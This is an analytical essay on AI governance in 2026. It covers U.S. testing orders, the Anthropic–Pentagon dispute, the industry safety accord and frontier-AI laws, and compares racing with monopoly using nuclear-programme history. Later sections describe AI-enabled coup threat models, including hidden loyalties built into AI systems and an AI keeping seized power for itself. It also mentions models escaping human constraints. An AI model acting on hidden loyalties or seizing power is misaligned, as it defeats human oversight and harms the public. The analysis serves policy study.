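On 21 May, Trump was due to sign an order on testing new AI models, but the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks had called the president that morning and reportedly passed on industry fears that voluntary reviews would turn into a licensing system, slow American companies and let China overtake them. Trump told reporters he did not want to "get in the way of" America's lead.

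He signed a version of the order on 2 June, without a ceremony. Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are good enough at hacking to qualify for review. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The draft had allowed 90 days. The order rules out any compulsory licence.

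A large lead is a better reason for accepting a delay than for refusing one. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the further ahead the leader is, the more precautions it can take without being overtaken. If American companies were six months ahead, a 30-day review would use up less than a sixth of that lead, because a company can go on developing its next model while officials test the last one. Frazier and Rozenshtein concede that a 90-day review would have been a real drawback, and that the government might not have had enough staff to test every model. They still thought the draft worth signing, partly because without settled rules officials would panic after the first serious attack.

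### Voluntary testing and a compulsory shutdown

Officials finished the testing framework in August but did not publish it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the framework seems to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. That would exempt the leading Chinese models, which worry U.S. officials most. During a review, a company would reportedly have to limit its own employees' use of the model. If so, the reviews could slow development, because companies now use their newest models to build the next ones.

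The secrecy keeps attackers from learning which hacking methods the government can detect. But Hickok (2026) objects in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that no outsider can check whether the NSA treats companies consistently, whereas regulators of drugs and cars publish their criteria and keep records that courts can review.

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export-control law to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the Wilson Center, the department acted after some of Anthropic's partners reported ways around the models' safeguards, and the measure temporarily limited access for anyone who is not a "US person" (roughly, a citizen or permanent resident). Anthropic took both models offline worldwide (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*).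 The government separately asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls this combination the functional equivalent of a licensing system that Congress never authorised. Companies that have seen the government shut down a model might reasonably treat a voluntary test as compulsory. This gives them more reason to be careful than a voluntary commitment would. But a company that does not know the standard cannot tell how much safety effort is enough, and may find it easier to stay on good terms with the White House. On the day Trump signed the order, Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute warned that officials with so much discretion could "weaponize" it against companies they were clashing with, such as Anthropic (quoted in O'Brien 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*).

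Five Democratic senators complained that sudden restrictions would drive customers to Chinese models. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Gioino that price mattered more than the restrictions. He added that Chinese officials were reportedly debating whether to cut foreigners off from China's best models.

### The White House Accord

By September the heads of the leading companies were publicly asking for a slower pace. On the 29th Trump brought several of them to the White House to sign the Accord on Super Intelligence, along with the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each company promised four layers of control:

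- monitoring of its models during training and use, including for attempts to hack other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes a line from the Accord: "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". For now there are no penalties, and nothing limits how fast a company may develop AI. Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Amodei called it "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility", according to Basu.

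Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the companies can define the scope of their own oversight. In Gan's model, audits of this kind do not slow a race. They could still expose a danger in time for directors to act, and securities law may give some force to listed companies' promises to hold them.

The companies had asked for help in slowing down together, but the agreement they got was that they would check themselves. This agreement did not slow the government down, and neither have most of the other safety measures it has accepted. The main exception is the shutdown in June, which was temporary.

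### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The American government has penalised one of its AI suppliers for insisting on limits to how its models could be used. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without a person's approval. The department wanted to be able to use them for any lawful purpose.

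Anthropic argued that its models were not reliable enough to control such weapons. It also argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI's ability to assemble a detailed picture of a person's life from data anyone can buy. Officials replied that the law already restricted surveillance of Americans, and that elected governments, not private companies, should decide how the armed forces operate. A commander also has good reason to worry about software whose maker might object to a mission.

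In early 2026 the defence department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on military systems, although it could have simply bought from another company. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wrote that his department had "kicked @AnthropicAI out of our building—forever". Within hours of the dispute coming to a head, OpenAI announced an agreement with the department. OpenAI said its contract included similar principles on surveillance and weapons, so the dispute may have been partly about who had the final say and about Anthropic's poor relations with the administration.

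Courts have so far disagreed in cases under two different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

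The appeals court's reasoning creates a problem for any careful supplier, because a company that can update a model or stop someone misusing it can also, in principle, disable it during a war. If the department treats that ability as a threat, suppliers have a reason to give it up. In June, a few months after one department punished Anthropic for limiting its models too much, another restricted the models because their safeguards were too easy to get around.

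### China's warnings and its computing power

On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for AI systems from development to use. The same month, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

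The essay is not binding, and the agency has promised a law but not yet produced one. Since 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public, but the assessment deals largely with forbidden political content. The Chinese companies' low grades in the AI Safety Index somewhat support the view that they would be less careful than the leading American companies, though xAI, an American company, did as badly as the worst of them.

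China is well behind the United States in computing power. In November the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. A single site is weak evidence about a whole country, but in 2025 Epoch had estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it tracked, and China 15%. China has plenty of electricity but too few good chips. Its best models are still only months behind American ones, because companies can learn from published research and from rivals' models without spending as much as those rivals.

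### Laws in Europe, California and New York

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that bind frontier AI companies. Each threshold in the table is a total number of calculations that a developer uses to train a model.

| | EU AI Act | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with the strictest duties | Over 10²⁵ calculations | Over 10²⁶, from companies with revenue above $500 million | As in California |
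| Main duties | Assess and reduce the most serious risks, secure the model and report serious incidents | Publish a safety policy and follow it, and report serious incidents within 15 days | Similar, with reports within 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |
| Start | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

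At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in about $1 million every eight minutes. At that rate, the European fine could reach about $2 billion, or 11 days of revenue. The European Commission can also make a company withdraw a model. The American laws probably do more through publicity and the threat of lawsuits than through fines.

None of the three laws limits the speed of development. New York's legislature originally voted to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's. In May 2026 European lawmakers agreed to postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027. One reason was that the technical standards were not ready, but the Commission had also presented the change as a way to make European companies more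 competitive. The duties for the most powerful models stayed in place.

### How antitrust law affects a slowdown

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact among AI companies to release better models later would be an obvious target. A safety motive may not protect it. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court said that only Congress could decide competition was harmful in an industry. Judges also tend to look at the effects on customers in the market concerned, so they might give little weight to a slowdown's benefits to everyone else, which are the main reason for it.

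Companies are not allowed to agree with one another to slow down, but each is still allowed to do so on its own, and they can lobby together for a law that slows them all down.

Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that public support for slowing AI by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. The subscribers will need to show that the companies made an agreement, which is hard to prove from essays and posts. But customers who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses, so even a weak case may make a company's lawyers nervous about safety talks.

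Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow such talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the idea. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The usual objection to exemptions is that rivals allowed to discuss safety in private could also discuss prices, or agree to hold back a cheaper product and claim it is dangerous. Companies can already share test results and safety techniques if they leave out commercial plans. Guidance would be less useful for an agreement on how fast to develop AI, because private customers could still sue even if a regulator promised not to.

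A legal limit on speed would avoid the problem, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Unlike a waiver, it would also bind a company that wanted to move faster than the others.

### The case for racing a hostile state

The main argument against such a limit is that it would not bind China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage, and that the free world's survival would depend on building it before authoritarian states did. He also argued that a wide lead would leave time to slow down near the end and make the technology safe. On this view, a government that holds back lets a more reckless one take the same risk, and then has to live under that government's power.

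To test the argument with invented figures, suppose a careful American project has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a hurried one has a 25% chance. If the rival state finishes first, the chance of a disaster is 40%.

| | American chance of finishing first | Total chance of disaster | Chance that the rival wins without a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States goes carefully | 60% | 22% | 24% |
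| It races, and the rival's effort stays the same | 90% | 26.5% | 6% |
| It races, and the rival speeds up too | 70% | 29.5% | 18% |

Racing makes a disaster more likely even though the rival is much more dangerous. Racing may still be worthwhile for someone who fears the rival's victory enough. In the second row, racing is better if that victory would be more than a quarter as bad as a disaster, which many Americans might believe. In the third row, the victory would have to be 25% worse than a disaster. The case for racing therefore depends heavily on how the rival responds.

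Critics reply that talk of a race helps to create one. Chinese leaders who hear that the United States intends to dominate AI have a reason to hurry, whatever their earlier plans were, and the Manhattan Project shows that a country can race hard against a rival that has dropped out. But American talk cannot be the only cause, because China announced in 2017, eight years before the Action Plan, that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030.

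Finishing first also may not bring the control that makes winning so valuable. The winner could lose control of its own system. A rival with nuclear weapons might still use them, or threaten to, if it expected to become powerless. A rival could also steal the winning model, and a lead of a few months might be too short to use.

If both governments believed this, each would do better to hold back as long as the other did. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, has drafted a treaty for such mutual restraint, led by the United States and China. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) describes a technical body that would track chips and evaluate models. The treaty would cover any cluster as powerful as 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That many chips fit in two servers,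 so small violations would be far easier to hide than an atmospheric nuclear test, though this is not true of a cluster the size of Colossus 2. Special inspections would need unanimous approval from the governing council, which would initially consist of the two countries. This suggests that either could block an inspection of its own sites. Disagreement over a similar veto was one reason the Baruch Plan failed.

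Neither government has come close to accepting such terms. In early October, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with President Xi, according to The Star (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). The *Qiushi* essay appeared the following month.

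## Technologies under a single controller

If rival companies and governments cannot agree to slow down, one alternative is to put a single organisation in charge of the technology. With nobody to race against, it could spend more time on safety. But its customers could not go elsewhere, and it might be powerful enough to silence the people it harmed. The closest historical examples are state nuclear programmes, which had no commercial competitors.

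### The shutdown fault at Chernobyl

The Soviet state designed, built, ran and inspected its own RBMK reactors, the type that exploded at Chernobyl, in Ukraine, in April 1986. Operators slow a reactor by lowering control rods that absorb neutrons. In an RBMK, a length of graphite hung below each rod, with 1.25 metres of water beneath it when the rod was fully raised. As the rod began to fall from that position, the graphite pushed the water out. Because graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water, this briefly strengthened the reaction at the bottom of the core. An emergency shutdown could therefore start with a surge of power.

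Engineers discovered this at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983. According to *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the chief design engineer told the other RBMK plants and promised to change the design, but never did. The plants also did not adopt his proposed limits on raising the rods. Many people apparently believed that the conditions in which the fault mattered would never arise. A translated letter on the website Forgotten Chernobyl mentions slightly smaller surges in earlier tests at the Chernobyl plant's unit 3 and at unit 4, the reactor that later exploded.

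On the night of the Chernobyl accident, the operators ran a test at much lower power than planned, with almost all the control rods raised. The IAEA's advisers thought the emergency shutdown was probably the decisive factor in the accident. They also blamed the operators for changing the test on the spot.

The Soviet nuclear regulator, which was too weak to resist pressure for production, had approved the Chernobyl reactor design even though it broke many of the country's rules. Secrecy also kept the staff at Chernobyl from learning what had caused a 1975 accident at a Leningrad reactor, which had revealed serious weaknesses. Even warnings that reached the leadership did not always lead to action. In 1979 the KGB reported construction flaws at Chernobyl to the Communist Party's Central Committee, which filed the report away, according to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *KGB Report on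 Construction Flaws at Chernobyl*.

In July 1986 the head of the Soviet government's investigation into the Chernobyl accident told the Politburo, the party's top leadership, that "RBMK reactors are potentially dangerous". According to the record of the meeting, published in *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020), Soviet nuclear plants had also had 1,042 emergency shutdowns in five years. Seven weeks later, Soviet experts told an international meeting in Vienna that the operators were almost entirely to blame, and did not mention the fault in the control rods.

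Lack of competition cannot fully explain the Soviet neglect of nuclear safety, because most American nuclear operators were also local monopolies when they founded their joint inspection body in 1979. But the American operators faced a separate regulator, lawsuits and a free press, while Soviet operators, designers and inspectors all answered to the Communist Party.

### Plutonium at Hanford and Mayak

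Hanford, in Washington State, and Mayak, in the Urals, made plutonium for bombs. Workers dissolved used reactor fuel to extract it, which released radioactive iodine. Half of this iodine decays every eight days, so waiting 16 days before dissolving the fuel leaves a quarter of it and waiting 90 days leaves about one part in 2,400, but a longer wait also delays the plutonium.

The Hanford plutonium plant released nearly 685,000 curies of radioactive iodine between 1944 and 1947, according to ACHRE, a committee that President Clinton appointed to investigate radiation experiments. General Groves refused to allow a practice evacuation because it would have threatened secrecy. In 1946 a Hanford biologist posed as an agriculture official to measure radiation in farm animals without telling their owners why. In 1954 managers discussed closing parts of the Columbia River to fishing. They did not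 warn the public about contaminated fish until many years later, partly because the contamination figures might have revealed how much plutonium the plant made and partly to avoid bad publicity.

Hanford also shows that a state monopoly can become safer. When the civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over in 1947, its advisers said that "the degree of risk justified in wartime is no longer appropriate". Longer cooling and better filters helped cut daily iodine emissions to a thousandth of their wartime peak by 1949.

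That December, however, Hanford dissolved fuel after only 16 days of cooling to test equipment for detecting Soviet plutonium plants. This "Green Run" released about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine. Goodman, who worked for the committee, found no sign in the available documents that anyone had weighed the risks against the benefits. The risk to residents turned out to be small, partly because it was winter and the cows were not grazing. Nobody had chosen winter for that reason, since scientists did not yet know that the iodine reached people through milk.

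Mayak did far more harm. Moscow kept demanding more bombs in less time, and 17,245 workers received excessive doses of radiation between 1948 and 1958, according to the Environment & Society Portal. From 1949 the plant poured radioactive waste into the Techa River, the main source of drinking water for many of the 28,000 people who lived along it. *Radioactive Contamination at Chelyabinsk-65, Russia* (Cochran, Norris and Suokko, 1993) reports that the waste exposed about 124,000 people along the wider river system and that nobody warned them. A study of the riverside residents found 37 cases of leukaemia, compared with an expected 14 to 23. The state began moving people away in 1953 and relocated 7,500 in total, but they had already received most of their dose, according to *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents* (Standring, Dowdall and Strand, 2009).

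A rival government may not expose a monopoly's failures, even when it knows about them. In 1957 the cooling failed in a tank of nuclear waste at Mayak, a Soviet plutonium plant. Some of the monitoring instruments had broken, and the radiation was too strong for anyone to repair them. The waste dried out, heated up and exploded. Soviet authorities evacuated more than 10,000 people without an official explanation, and admitted the accident only in 1989. The CIA had a clear picture of it by 1960 but kept quiet, partly to avoid questions about Hanford, a similar plant in the United States.

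These plants had no commercial rivals but were part of an arms race. In the Wilson Center's *Plutopia*, the historian Kate Brown describes how advances at each plant spurred production at the other. Their early record is therefore evidence about racing as much as about monopoly. Chernobyl is a better test of monopoly because it made electricity and did not have to outproduce an American plant. However, the ministry behind its design also built the Soviet Union's bombs.

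Brown also describes how both governments gave the plants' permanent workers good housing and medical care, which helped keep them loyal. Temporary workers often received the largest doses, and nobody monitored them.

### Leaders who depend on few supporters

*Selectorate theory* offers a general explanation for this kind of favouritism. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2020) defines the *selectorate* as everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. (Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, who models AI races, is a different person.) The *winning coalition* is the smallest group whose support keeps the leader in power. A leader can reward this group with private goods, such as houses and well-paid jobs, or provide public goods that benefit everyone, such as safe reactors.

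Suppose $1 billion of safety work is worth $1,000 to each citizen. A leader who depends on 1,000 people could instead give each of them $1 million, which they would prefer. A leader who depends on 10 million people could give each only $100, so the safety work would win more support. Safety work becomes the better choice for the leader when they depend on more than 1 million people.

A large selectorate also helps a leader with a small coalition. If a challenger needs only 1,000 supporters and can choose them from 10 million people, a current coalition member who defects is unlikely to get a place in the new coalition. Members therefore stay loyal even if the leader keeps much of the money.

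Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors tested the theory in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003) and found that countries with larger coalitions had better health, more literacy and faster growth. But their measure of coalition size was closely correlated with democracy, and Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, showed that the book's statistical method attributed their shared effects to coalition size alone. When Clarke and Stone controlled for democracy properly, 33 of 70 results lost significance or reversed. The book had linked the largest coalitions to 13.5 extra years of life expectancy, an estimate more than four times too large.

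The theory's defenders accepted the statistical criticism but presented new tests in which coalition size still predicted public goods. The theory is harder to apply to dictatorships. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* questions whether its main concepts are useful in countries without effective rules for replacing a leader, which was largely true of the Soviet Union. The statistics also don't directly measure the safety of dangerous technology. Secrecy like that at Hanford may also limit the theory, because voters cannot demand protection from a danger that their government hides from them.

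### AI that replaces a ruler's supporters

Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials to carry out orders, and they can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could remove the need for this cooperation once it surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. They describe three ways this could happen. The head of a government or company could replace staff with AI systems that obey only that person. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into systems that an army or ministry later adopts. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan and carry out a coup.

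A plot that needs fewer people is also easier to hide. If each helper independently has a 1% chance of exposing a coup, one that needs 1,000 helpers will almost certainly leak, while one that needs ten has about a 10% chance of leaking.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that the AI would hand power to the plotters. In a LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter points out that the plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power and could not easily use other people to control it. An AI with its own goals might keep the power for itself. That risk might deter a careful plotter, but an overconfident one could go ahead and cause an even worse outcome.

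An AI that does exactly what its controller wants does not cause accidents, but it is also well suited to staging a coup. Making AI more obedient can therefore reduce one danger while increasing the other. The controller has some reason to prevent accidents, because they can hurt it too, but it benefits from a successful coup. Safe deployment must therefore include limits on what the controller can do to other people, and self-interest gives the controller no reason to accept them.

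### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose control gradually, without anybody plotting to take it, through decisions that may each seem sensible to the people making them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A company that replaces workers with cheaper AI gains an advantage, and its competitors have to follow. A government that taxes AI companies instead of workers has less to lose by ignoring workers. AI companies can then use their wealth to influence laws and public debate, which makes the change harder to reverse.

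Competition drives much of this process, so a single controller might be able to slow it. But people would then depend on that controller's goodwill.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. This is doubtful, because people would still have votes, unions and courts when the first large job losses came, and could use them to demand limits. Whether they would act in time depends on how quickly they noticed and how much the country had come to rely on AI.

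### Oil wealth and the intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI to oil in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). A government funded by taxes gains from having educated, productive citizens, but one funded by oil can hire foreign engineers and buy the loyalty of its security forces, so it has less reason to invest in everyone else. Drago and Laine expect that as AI replaces workers, starting with new recruits, employers and governments will get less in return for wages, schools and welfare, and will stop paying for them.

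*AI Risk and the Resource Curse* makes a similar comparison, quoting the World Bank's warning that developing countries heavily dependent on raw materials face higher risks of conflict and poor governance.

The comparison with AI is uncertain because researchers disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil-rich countries were less democratic than others. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods and reported in 2011 that growing dependence on oil did not make them less democratic. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that the harm appeared only after the 1970s, when governments in developing countries captured profits that had previously gone to foreign companies. If they are right, the danger from AI would depend partly on whether its profits went to the government or to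 companies the government had to tax.

The least convincing step in the argument is that a state will neglect people it doesn't need economically. Pensioners produce little for the state, yet democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards. These examples suggest that people without economic value can still be treated well if they have political power when the new wealth arrives, though the examples are less reassuring if AI also lets a ruler ignore voters.

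### Racing or monopoly

Several models suggest that a sole developer would be more careful than one with competitors. Inspectors would also have only one project to monitor, and that project would have no rivals to reassure. With five projects, there are ten pairs of rivals, and each project in a pair may need proof that the other is showing restraint. If something went wrong with a single project, the public would know which organisation was responsible.

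Having a single controller does not guarantee clear responsibility. The IAEA criticised the Soviet nuclear industry for its lack of clear lines of responsibility, and at the Politburo meeting after Chernobyl, representatives of different agencies blamed one another. A national monopoly may not end the race either. If the United States merged its AI companies into one project, that project would still compete with China, as Hanford competed with Mayak. The project could have the secrecy of a monopoly and still be rushed by the race.

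Suppose a race has a 20% chance of ending in disaster and a worldwide monopoly has an 8% chance, but a sole controller has a 30% chance of seriously abusing its power. Suppose also that such abuse is half as bad as a disaster, and treat the two risks as separate. If the race leaves several controllers who keep one another in check, the race is the better choice, because the monopoly's 30-point increase in the chance of abuse outweighs its 12-point reduction in the chance of disaster. But a race may also produce a single dominant winner. If that happens half the time, and the winner is as likely to abuse its power as the monopoly, the monopoly adds only 15 points to the chance of abuse and becomes the better choice.

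The figures are invented, but they show why a monopoly should not be compared only with lasting competition. In many race models the winner takes everything, so racing only delays the monopoly and gives it to whoever was fastest. The figures also show the value of limiting abuse, because if safeguards cut the monopoly's chance of abuse to 15%, the monopoly would be better than the race in both cases.

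### Dividing control of one project

Several governments could own a single AI project together. The Baruch Plan proposed something similar for nuclear technology and failed, but Intelsat, a less ambitious international organisation, succeeded. From 1964 it ran the first worldwide network of communications satellites. The United States had the best technology and began with about 61% of the votes. Agreements that took effect in 1973 limited any member to 40%. This suggests that a leading country may agree to share control if it keeps a lot of influence at first. However, the United States gave up much less by sharing control of satellites than it would by sharing control of a technology that might decide wars.

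Another approach is to require several bodies to approve dangerous uses. Suppose that each of three bodies has a 20% chance of wrongly approving an abuse. If they decide independently, all three will approve it only 0.8% of the time. If one person appoints and can dismiss them all, that chance could be close to 20%, just as a single crash could defeat several of a bomb's safeguards at once. Requiring more approvals also blocks more legitimate uses. If each body independently refuses 10% of them, the three together block 27%.

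Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects make and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for hidden loyalties and share their most capable AI with several other organisations. They also recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one system would not affect them all. Using several suppliers would preserve some of the competition that a monopoly is meant to remove. Sharing the most capable AI also gives thieves and careless users more opportunities to cause harm.

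Outsiders also need to know how a project uses AI internally, since a coup could begin with systems that the project never releases. The project could report what its AI agents work on, whose orders they follow and who has access to the strongest models. Some details would have to stay secret, as some details of plutonium production did. But the people along the Techa River needed to know that the water was dangerous, and telling them would not have revealed how to make a bomb. Somebody outside the plant also needed the power to stop the dumping.
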